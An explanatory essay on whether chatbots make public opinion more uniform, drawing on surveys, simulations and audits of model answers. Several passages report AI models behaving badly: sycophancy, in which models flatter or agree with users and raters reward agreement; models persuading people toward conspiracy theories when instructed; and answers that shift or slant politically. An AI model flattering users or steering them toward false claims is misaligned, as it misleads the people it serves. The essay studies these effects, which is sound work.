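# How chatbot answers on contested issues affect public opinion and the diversity of views

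## What would it mean for chatbots to make public opinion more uniform?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They answer questions on almost anything, including contested issues such as whether a city should cap rents, who started a war, or whether abortion is wrong. Hundreds of millions of people now use a handful of these products, and researchers have begun to ask how public opinion changes when so many people can get their account of a dispute from so few sources. Some expect opinions to become more alike, reversing the effect of social media. Others expect people to drift further apart because a chatbot can adapt to each user. Still others hope that people will deliberate better.

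Each of these products runs on a large language model. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes whole passages by repeating this prediction. They then train it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it answers questions helpfully and follows the company's rules on tone and controversial subjects. A company's decision during this further training can affect the answers that every user receives.

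Two people who ask a chatbot the same question can get different answers, because the model writes each answer anew, with some randomness in its choice of words, and many chatbots also search the web or draw on earlier conversations. A chatbot's default answer is the one it gives when the user has provided no instructions about slant and no information about their own views. Once users reveal their views, the answer may shift toward those views. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for its user.

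### Framing and epistemic diversity

Suppose a city council votes seven to five to raise the local minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. One account opens with the 40,000 workers who will earn a fifth more, adds that the wage had not risen for four years, and mentions restaurant owners' objections near the end. Another opens with the divided council and a restaurant owner who expects to cut shifts, and mentions the workers only in the last paragraph. Every sentence in both accounts is true, but a reader of the first will probably think better of the vote than a reader of the second.

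The two accounts differ in framing, which is the choice of facts, words, order and emphasis used to present an issue. Both would pass a fact-check, so checking a chatbot's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it influences its users. Even a careful chatbot can't avoid framing, because a 200-word reply has to open with something and leave most things out. If it lays out what supporters and critics argue, it still has to choose which two camps to include and which arguments to attribute to each.

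Framing can also change the reasons people have for their views, which opinion polls do not usually record. Five residents of that city might start with five different concerns. One worries about small shops, one thinks wages should be left to union bargaining and not set by councils, one has watched her rent double, one believes that the rich have a religious duty to the poor, and one remembers a factory that moved away. If all five ask a chatbot and come away arguing about the same estimate of jobs lost, they may still be split on the vote as before, and a pollster who asks only whether they are for or against will find no change. But epistemic diversity, the range of claims, reasons and perspectives in circulation, will have shrunk. Conversely, people can reach similar conclusions while each keeps their own reasons.

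### Average shift, spread and partisan gap

Even if we look only at people's positions and not their reasons, "more uniform" is ambiguous. Suppose five people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and their ratings are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their mean is 50. We can measure their spread, or how far their opinions lie from one another, by the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), which is 28.3 here.

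Now suppose the people at 10 and 30 support one party, the people at 70 and 90 support another, and the person at 50 supports neither. The partisan gap is the difference between the average opinions of the two parties' supporters, which here is 80 minus 20, or 60.

| What happens | Opinions afterwards | Mean | Standard deviation | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 | 60 |
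| Everyone moves up 5 | 15, 35, 55, 75, 95 | 55 | 28.3 | 60 |
| Everyone moves a tenth of the way to 60 | 15, 33, 51, 69, 87 | 51 | 25.5 | 54 |
| Everyone moves a tenth further from 50 | 6, 28, 50, 72, 94 | 50 | 31.1 | 66 |
| The people at 30 and 70 trade opinions | 10, 70, 50, 30, 90 | 50 | 28.3 | 20 |

When everyone moves up 5, the average shift (the change in the group's mean) is the largest in the table, but the five people disagree exactly as much as before. A chatbot that nudged everyone in a country to the left or right by the same amount would matter a great deal for elections without making people's views more alike.

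When everyone moves a tenth of the way to 60, the mean barely changes but the spread falls, and this fall in spread is convergence. More generally, if each person moves a fraction *k* of the way from their opinion *x* to a common point *t*, their new opinion is (1 − *k*)*x* + *kt*. The mean moves by *k* times the distance between *t* and the old mean, while the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − *k*, whatever the value of *t*. If the common point had been 50 instead of 60, the mean would not have moved, but the spread would still have fallen to 25.5. An experimenter who reports only the average shift can therefore find no effect in a group whose members have grown closer together, or a large effect in a group where everyone is as far apart as before.

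The last row shows that the partisan gap can shrink while the spread stays the same. The five opinions are the same as before, but we can now infer much less about a person's opinion from their party. Researchers do not always distinguish the two measures, and "polarization" can refer to either. For example, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses it for the gap in average choices between people who initially leaned one way and people who initially leaned the other.

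### What a population effect requires

The table is based on the assumption that everyone's opinion changes. In an actual country, chatbots would narrow the spread of opinion only if several conditions were met at once.

Chatbots can make public opinion more uniform only if enough people ask them about contested issues. Their answers must also be similar across users and across companies' products, so that people move toward the same position. A chatbot that gives each user a better case for what they already believed would leave users' views where they were or push them apart. The answers must change people's opinions and not just inform them, since a person can learn a good deal about rent control and keep the same view of it. These changes must last beyond the conversation, and other influences, such as television, online videos and arguments with relatives, must not cancel them out.

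The effect of chatbots on public opinion depends on how far a conversation moves people, how many people have one, and how long the change lasts, so weakness in any of these limits the total. Suppose a conversation moves those who have it by 4 points on average. If half the population has such a conversation and half of the movement fades within a month, the average shift left in the population is 1 point, before counting the influence of other sources. This calculation leaves out people who never use a chatbot but may still hear its account from a friend, or read it in an article whose author used one.

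Single studies settle little here because each tends to test only part of this structure. An experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot can't show whether they would have asked it the same things at home. Comparing thousands of answers can show that they resemble each other, but not whether anyone believed them.

### How many people ask

ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to a figure OpenAI gave journalists around the start of December 2026 (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg). That total includes people who only wanted a recipe or a piece of code, so surveys are a better measure of how many people ask chatbots about public affairs.

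*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier. Gemini was second, at about a quarter. Roughly four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. In an August 2025 Pew survey, 2% of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, but the question was worded differently, so the two surveys cannot be compared to show a trend.

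Gottfried and colleagues also report that six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. This figure may matter more. These readers may never have chosen to consult an AI system. If the summaries frame disputes in similar ways, more people are exposed to that framing than the number of chatbot users suggests.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in which 8% said they were doing so, although one might expect political use to be heaviest around elections. Three months earlier, in July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had suggested that the midterms might be the first in which US voters used AI "in meaningful numbers". According to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of that 8% wanted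 candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. These breakdowns are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points.

Use of chatbots for news is similar outside the United States, but it has grown more. The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, bases its annual *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that such use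 was not rising in the UK and the US.

Far more people still get news from other sources than from chatbots. In the same survey, 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). These sources could cancel out any effect chatbots have on public opinion.

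Chatbots narrow the spread of opinion less when fewer people consult them. Suppose a fifth of a country holds each of the five opinions, and those who consult a chatbot move a tenth of the way to 60. The standard deviation falls from 28.3 to 25.5 if everyone consults one, to 26.9 if a random half do, and to 28.1 if a random 8% do. The last change is smaller than the sampling error in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

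However, some groups are more likely than others to ask. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right, probably because people there follow the news more closely. This could make convergence easier than the raw shares suggest, since people at the ends of the scale contribute most to the spread. In the example, the standard deviation falls to 26.1 if only the people at 10 and 90 move a tenth of the way to 60, compared with 27.7 if only those at 30 and 70 do. But it seems doubtful that committed partisans would move as readily as anyone else.

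People who use chatbots are also more likely to trust news from them (44%, against 20% of all respondents). When asked how they use chatbots for news, 42% of users mentioned asking follow-up questions and 33% mentioned judging whether a source is reliable. These requests leave more room for framing than a request for the day's headlines, because the user is asking the chatbot to interpret.

### What people ask about

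Surveys depend on what respondents remember and are willing to report. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) instead analyzed 4.30 million chatbot conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them.

"Political" here broadly covers any message that deals with real-world public power or the business of governing, so a question about how a welfare benefit works counts alongside an argument about a president. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled the messages, and Zu compared its labels with human coding of 3,000 messages. The model caught 92% of the messages that the human coders considered political, but the coders disagreed with 23% of those it had marked as political, so the method tends to overcount political messages.

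Most of the political messages were practical. Zu sorted nearly 249,000 of them by purpose and found that 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document, and 9.4% involved opinion and argument. In the largest of the three collections Zu used, only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections and voting, far fewer than were about policy and government services.

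It would be a mistake to conclude that practical requests leave opinion alone. Someone who wants a tax form translated is unlikely to come away with a new view of taxation. Someone who asks what a new immigration law does gets an account of a contested subject, with a framing, and may be less on guard than a person who came to argue. And in the largest collection only 8.2% of political conversations contained any stance of the user's own. Where users give no hint of their views, a sycophantic model has little to agree with, and the default answer is probably close to what most of them read. (A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have its hints from there.)

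How the conversations came to be public limits all of this:

- WildChat, with about 3.18 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, comes from free chatbot services on the website Hugging Face, whose users first had to consent to the collection and possible release of what they typed. Political content appeared in 3.3%.
- LMSYS-Chat, with about 991,000 conversations from April to August 2023, comes from a site where people try out and compare models. The share was 3.9%.
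- ShareChat, with about 129,000, consists of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude chose to publish through a link. The share was 18.7%.

None of these is a random sample of chatbot users, and Zu warns against reading the percentages as the rate at which people discuss politics with AI. Nearly three quarters of the pooled conversations come from WildChat, so the 3.9% mostly describes people who agreed to release their chats. Some of them may have asked their more sensitive political questions elsewhere. People who publish a conversation presumably pick ones they think others will want to read, which would help explain the much higher figure for ShareChat. For scale, Zu cites Meta's estimate that politics made up about 6% of what US users saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020. The comparison is loose because a chatbot user has to raise the subject, while a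 Facebook user sees whatever is in the feed.

The share also changes over time. When the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, political content in American WildChat conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of political conversations in which users took a stance rose by 8.5 points. Stance-taking did not clearly change outside the United States. A two-year average can therefore understate how much people consult chatbots when opinions are most open to change. Zu coded only the users' side of each conversation and did not examine what the chatbots replied at those moments or whether the replies changed anyone's views.

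## Why do some expect chatbots to reverse the effects of social media?

A social media company picks different posts for each user, while a chatbot gives roughly the same default answer to everyone who asks the same thing. If enough people switch from feeds to chatbots, their beliefs about the world might grow more alike. Early in 2026 the journalist Dylan Matthews proposed a theory along these lines, the philosopher Dan Williams extended it, and John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to quantify it.

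### Converging and diverging media

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes communication technologies that drive people's pictures of reality apart (diverging media) from those that bring them closer together (converging media). Diverging media usually have this effect by giving people more claims, and more varied ones, than they had before.

Matthews's classic example of divergence is the printing press. It let Lutherans spread their ideas in bulk, which earlier heretics such as the Hussites and Lollards could not do. Drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, he thinks another effect was more fundamental. When scribes copied every book by hand, a monk had little chance to read conflicting texts side by side. Print made this easy, so readers noticed contradictions, argued over them and added new ones. The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans, but the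 contradictions remained. His modern example is social media, because ranking algorithms show each user a selection of posts that may flatly contradict what the same company shows a neighbour.

He puts American network television news from the 1950s through the 1990s on the converging side. The newscasts of NBC, ABC and CBS drew 90% of the sets in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s and still drew 75% in the mid-1970s. A channel with only two rivals gains little by being different, unlike one with dozens, and the three networks' programmes became very similar. They also all relied on sources such as politicians, diplomats and official spokesmen, whose views covered a narrow range. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that high production costs and a limited broadcast spectrum kept competitors out.

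Burn-Murdoch groups radio with television, but a commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) disputes this for the United States, saying radio there was cheap enough for local stations to serve minority tastes. If that is right, convergence depends on the number of outlets and the cost of starting one. Today's leading chatbots look more like television than radio in both respects.

A medium can lead people to converge on something false or unjust. In the network era, Matthews writes, television brought Americans together around a limited and slanted consensus. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble, because the mood of the country and of the newsrooms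 had changed. Vox also argues that the government found it easier to wage war on false grounds when few outlets questioned it.

Matthews suspects that chatbots are a converging medium, based mostly on one case. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and people on the social network X argued over whether she had tried to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not and that the agent's use of lethal force was unjustified, which annoyed many of the conservatives in the thread. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave Matthews similar answers. He attributes the agreement to companies training their models on very similar text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes a similar change of mind by a writer who had expected AI fakes to fracture shared reality further.

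Matthews's main reservation is sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports a user's delusions is far from a common reference point. He says he doesn't know, but guesses that this happens to a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to train it out.

His theory also doesn't directly address public opinion as pollsters measure it, because a "sense of reality" is mainly about facts. Two people can agree on which way a car was moving and still disagree about immigration enforcement, so their beliefs about the event could converge without their opinions getting any closer.

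### Williams's argument that chatbots favour experts

In his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026), Williams took up Matthews's idea and argued that the convergence is towards expert opinion. In passages that Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams calls social media a "democratising technology" because it moved power from experts and editors to ordinary people, with their beliefs, biases and ways of talking. He argues that in Western democracies this helped ideas that elites had marginalised, including xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science. He calls chatbots "technocratising" because they move influence back towards experts.

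The argument starts from Williams's claim that the models' output is heavily skewed towards expert opinion and the way experts communicate. The reason for this isn't obvious, since developers train the models on rants as well as textbooks. Hanania (2026), a columnist who backs Williams, points to a tilt towards sources that elites consider credible, combined with the models' ability to reason. Roper replies that the training text also contains the prejudices found on social media, and that the models do not always express expert consensus accurately.

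Another weakness is that chatbots' web searches can turn up sites built to influence their answers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by the Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited a website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the US election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site, which he built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Voters who relied on those answers might well have converged on views other than those of experts. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, found a related problem in Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results and reach more Americans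 than chatbots do.

Williams also argues that AI companies and social media companies have different financial incentives. A social media company sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it profits from content that provokes them. AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and partisan or false answers make that product worse and expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, strengthens this argument by pointing out that AI companies build first for businesses. Lawyers and bankers can't use a model that gets facts wrong, and the public benefits from the accuracy these customers demand.

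This holds only while AI companies' revenue comes from people who want accuracy. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes how AI companies are turning to advertising, and how OpenAI's search feature and Atlas browser set off a race for data on users' behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to please them, which could make its chatbot more sycophantic.

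The last step in the argument is that chatbots are better placed than human experts to persuade people. An expert has limited time, may never have heard the odd claim that worries someone, and can be condescending, sometimes on purpose. A chatbot can address a parent's particular reason for distrusting a vaccine and go through the evidence as many times as the parent likes. It is also polite, which Williams thinks matters because people resist corrections that make them feel looked down on. Hanania adds that conspiracy theorists often know more about their subject than anyone who argues with them, so a human fact-checker would need days to catch up. He also expects people who rely on a chatbot for homework and car trouble to trust it on politics too.

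However, a chatbot can use its patience and encyclopaedic recall to argue for false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models substantially changed average belief in both directions. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The last step of Williams's argument therefore depends on the earlier ones, because a patient chatbot moves people towards experts' views only if its maker has reasons to keep it accurate and succeeds in doing so.

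Williams calls his argument highly speculative and bases it largely on his own use of chatbots, according to a summary of the essay by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. He also concedes that experts can be biased and that the diversity of views might suffer, both of which affect whether people should defer to experts at all.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to weaken the authority of experts. His opening example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and responded to doubts by citing his own standing. Page's prediction seems compatible with the earlier one, although it appears to be the opposite. If anyone can ask a chatbot what the rest of a field thinks, experts who disagree with the field lose influence to its consensus.

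### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch's article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, appeared on 28 March 2026 and used the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans' political views. A critique in UnHerd (2026) describes his method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play members of the public, giving half of them opinions from the survey data and the other half none. These simulated users then discussed a range of political subjects with each of the main chatbots. He estimated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of their initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

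He concluded that chatbots would nudge people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to experts' views. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right.

No real person's opinion changed in this exercise. Burn-Murdoch measured the direction of the chatbots' replies relative to people's opinions but assumed the size of the effect.

The assumption accounts for much of the result. With *k* = 0.2 in the previous section's formula, users who all get the same reply must end up with a standard deviation a fifth smaller, however extreme that reply is. For the five people in that section's table, it falls from 28.3 to 22.6. A simulation like this is useful for showing where the replies lie and whether they depend on who is asking.

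We can add sycophancy to the formula by letting the reply depend on who is asking. Suppose the reply lies a fraction *s* of the way from the chatbot's default position *t* to the user's own opinion *x*. The new opinion is then 0.8*x* + 0.2[(1 − *s*)*t* + *sx*], and the standard deviation of opinions is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2*s*. With no sycophancy (*s* = 0), it falls by 20%. If the reply is halfway between the default and the user's opinion, it falls by 10%, and if the chatbot agrees with everyone, it doesn't fall at all. People move apart only when *s* is above 1, meaning the chatbot's replies are more extreme than the users' own opinions.

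Burn-Murdoch's design allows at least a rough check for sycophancy, so UnHerd's accusation that he completely ignores it seems too harsh. If chatbots adjust their answers to suit their users, simulated users with assigned opinions should get replies closer to those opinions than simulated users without them do. But real users may reveal their views over months of conversation, and simulated users have no such history. Audits that compare the answers given to different kinds of user are a better test.

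UnHerd's complaint about the 20% weight is more damaging. Burn-Murdoch supported that weight with a study in *Science* by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, which tested models instructed to persuade people. People who ask an ordinary question get an answer from a model that has not been told to persuade them, and they may not be open to persuasion anyway. If the true weight were 2%, the standard deviation in the example would fall only to 27.7. Any weight above zero gives an effect in the predicted direction, but the effect could be too small to matter. It would probably be small if *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is right that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

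UnHerd also objects that a language model's apparent change of belief is poor evidence about people. This objection matters less because, by UnHerd's own account, the calculation used only the simulated user's starting opinion and the chatbot's reply, not any change in the user's opinion. The objection still applies to the simulated users' questions, since real people may ask different ones or word them differently.

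### Did social media cause the divisions?

Chatbots can reverse the effects attributed to social media only if social media actually had them. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist, and notes that polarization in the United States began in the 1970s, decades before Facebook. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, cites research that found no link between seeing posts from Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The posts mostly reached a small group of highly partisan Republicans. But this is weak evidence about social media in general, since a foreign campaign makes up a tiny part of what people see there.

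Research on the feeds themselves gives more reason to think they matter. Asia Times argues that negative content spreads more readily than positive content, citing a 2024 study by Knutson and colleagues of about 30 million Twitter posts from 182 US news sources. Scientific American reports on an experiment in which researchers reduced polarization by altering people's feeds through a browser tool, though nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Feeds probably add to hostility between parties, but a trend that began in the 1970s must have other causes too, and switching from feeds to chatbots would not remove those.

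Williams has a partial answer, because his thesis doesn't require social media to have changed many minds. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argued that it mostly revealed popular beliefs that already existed and made them respectable. This means the 1970s are no great problem for him, but it makes the task he sets chatbots harder. If people held these beliefs before they used social media, taking it away won't change their minds, and the chatbots' answers will have to persuade them.

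### Where the centre lies and who can move it

"Moderate" has no fixed meaning. From Arse to Elbow objects that it is not simply the average of everyone's opinion, and the case of Howard K. Smith shows how far the respectable position can move within a few years. What counts as moderate also varies between countries. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask them whom to vote for, and the Danish researchers consider them unsuitable for election advice. This objection does not dispute the prediction that views will converge, but it weakens the reassuring claim that they will converge on the centre.

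The companies can also change the positions their chatbots take. Roper worries that the public has exchanged media owners for AI owners who care even less about holding power to account. On the right, Vice President JD Vance accused the people building AI on 1 December 2026 of pushing their politics on users. He named Musk as a possible exception, but *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (Molloy, 2026) calls Musk the one person "who's been caught doing it". Users may not notice when a chatbot's positions change. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study of the 2024 US election in which models' answers shifted abruptly on particular dates. Some of the shifts coincided with updates, and others had no visible cause.

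Hanania replies that slanted models work badly and sell badly. When Google instructed an early Gemini to add diversity to its pictures, it produced images of Black Nazis. When Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", its posts came to resemble those of neo-Nazi accounts, and he reversed course. Hanania argues that most people buy what is useful, whatever its politics, and points to the "Freedom Phone", which conservative influencers promoted for $500 but which was a rebranded Chinese handset that normally sold for $119. He also cites an analysis by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues of 1,671,841 requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Republican-leaning accounts made more of the requests, yet the two services more often judged Republicans' posts to be untrue, so Musk's ownership evidently hadn't made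 Grok tell the right what it wanted to hear.

But both of the failures Hanania cites were crude and widely noticed. He accepts that Grok still has a subtle right-wing tilt, and a slight preference for one framing of a minimum-wage vote probably would not make a model worse at writing code. Cable television is also a discouraging precedent. According to Vox, when starting a channel became cheaper, Fox News and MSNBC appeared and served audiences that the three networks had neglected.

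Even so, people who choose chatbots by party would not necessarily drift apart. In the earlier example, the five people had a partisan gap of 60. With Burn-Murdoch's 20% weight, that gap would fall to 48 if they all used the same chatbot, and to 52 if one party's supporters used a chatbot that replies at 40 and the other's used one that replies at 60. The gap would widen only if the two chatbots were further apart than the parties' supporters already are. With replies at 5 and 95, for example, it would rise to 66.

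## Do all users get the same account of a controversy?

Chatbots can pull people towards a common view only if different people get much the same answer. When researchers compare answers without telling the model anything about the user, they mostly find that the answers are alike, though less so than people often claim. But the answer to the same question can change a lot, sometimes to the other side of the issue, when researchers vary who appears to be asking.

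### The range of claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured how many different claims people would see if they each asked about the same topic in their own way. They inserted each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and Narendra Modi, into 200 templates taken from real ChatGPT requests. They sent the resulting requests to 27 models released between 2023 and 2025.

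Another language model split the answers into about 70 million single claims. A program then put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. This rule matters for controversies because the usual measures of similarity between texts don't distinguish agreement from contradiction. One such measure gives a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 between the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he isn't.

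If *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*, the diversity score is

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species. The score is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. Suppose chatbots make four claims about rent control, which are that it protects sitting tenants, discourages building, worsens maintenance and keeps neighbourhoods stable. If each makes up a quarter of the total, the score is 4. If the claim about building makes up 85% and the others 5% each, the score falls to 1.8 because most users will read the same claim, even though all four still appear.

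For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the method to the top 20 and top 40 pages that Google returned for each topic. No model matched the 40 pages, which scored 3,110. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, about 16% lower. GPT-5 and the best of the models that could draw on web pages roughly matched the 20 pages. The true gap is probably larger, because the samples of web pages were too small to capture all the rare claims.

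Most models scored much lower than GPT-5. The average score was about 940 when models relied only on what they had learned in training, and about 1,600 when the researchers supplied passages from web pages (a method called retrieval). Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so keep repeating the most likely claims. Newer models generally gave more diverse answers than older ones in three of the four model families, the exception being Alibaba's Qwen.

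This is good evidence that chatbots offer a population fewer claims than the web does, but it doesn't show what any one person reads. Few people read 40 pages about a topic, and if everyone clicks on the first search result, they all get the same account too. The score also counts false claims, so a page that blames a war on a baseless conspiracy theory adds to the web's measured diversity, even though chatbot users lose nothing of value by not seeing it.

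The most common claims were broad ones, such as the definition of democracy. In the plotted examples, the tenth most common claim appeared half as often as the first. So people who ask about a topic in different ways probably get the same textbook outline but different details.

That outline also tends to reflect English-language sources. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries they could test, and did not reflect the local articles more for any of them. However, all the requests were in English, and the language of a question can greatly affect the answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir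 Putin when they were asked in Russian but only 19% when they were asked in English.

### Are rival companies' models alike?

Even if each model keeps giving the same claims, people could get different accounts by using different companies' products. Wright and colleagues found that the best models of the four families differed considerably in which claims they made most often, so asking several of them should turn up more claims than asking one. But all of them were more similar to one another than to the web pages.

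For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Different models' answers were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek used several identical phrases.

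These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested this by selecting pairs of answers that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the "hivemind" similarity therefore arises because answers to the same question share a subject and format. This doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

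Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' finding that metaphors about time form two clusters, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. With 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside dozens of rarer comparisons. The claims in the study by Wright and colleagues followed a similar pattern, with one dominant answer and many rare ones. Neither Schaeffer's team nor Jiang's asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether humans would have been more original.

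Most of these requests were for creative writing and similar tasks, so the result is weak evidence about answers on abortion or immigration. Audits of political slant are more relevant. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. One questionnaire had 1,540 items from Pew surveys, so the models' answers could be compared with those of Americans. They were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of all the items, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

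Models also share a lean when they edit other people's words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the original meaning. The models nudged the posts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. But the same models were favourable to atheism when asked for a statement about it, so a model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how it will frame a topic for a user.

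Even when chatbots share a lean, their users can read different accounts of a controversy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Even Grok leaned left more often than not, although the Financial Times analysis, as Hvylya summarises it, found that Grok pulled most users to the right. The disagreement about Grok suggests that a chatbot's measured lean depends heavily on the questions and the model version.

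Timoneda's study also shows that systems differ in whether they take a position at all, which questionnaires tend to hide because they press the model to choose an option. When users who had revealed nothing about themselves asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. Its average was mildly liberal, at 6.8 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The other five systems declined to take a position at least 98% of the time, usually by setting out both sides.

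### Where the default answer comes from

Tsirtsis and colleagues, like Matthews, suspect that rival models resemble each other partly because their training text overlaps. Jiang and colleagues add that developers may be training models on text that other models generated. They concede that nobody outside the companies can be sure, because training details are secret.

The next influence is human ratings. In the standard method, which Timoneda describes, a model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt and people rank them from best to worst. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings and then adjusts the first to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used only about 33,000 prompts for this step with an early model. If the raters prefer a measured tone and a paragraph for each side, every user will get more answers like that, even on topics that no rater saw. But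 raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which teaches the model to agree with its users. The same ratings can therefore make answers more uniform among users who don't reveal their views, but more varied among those who do.

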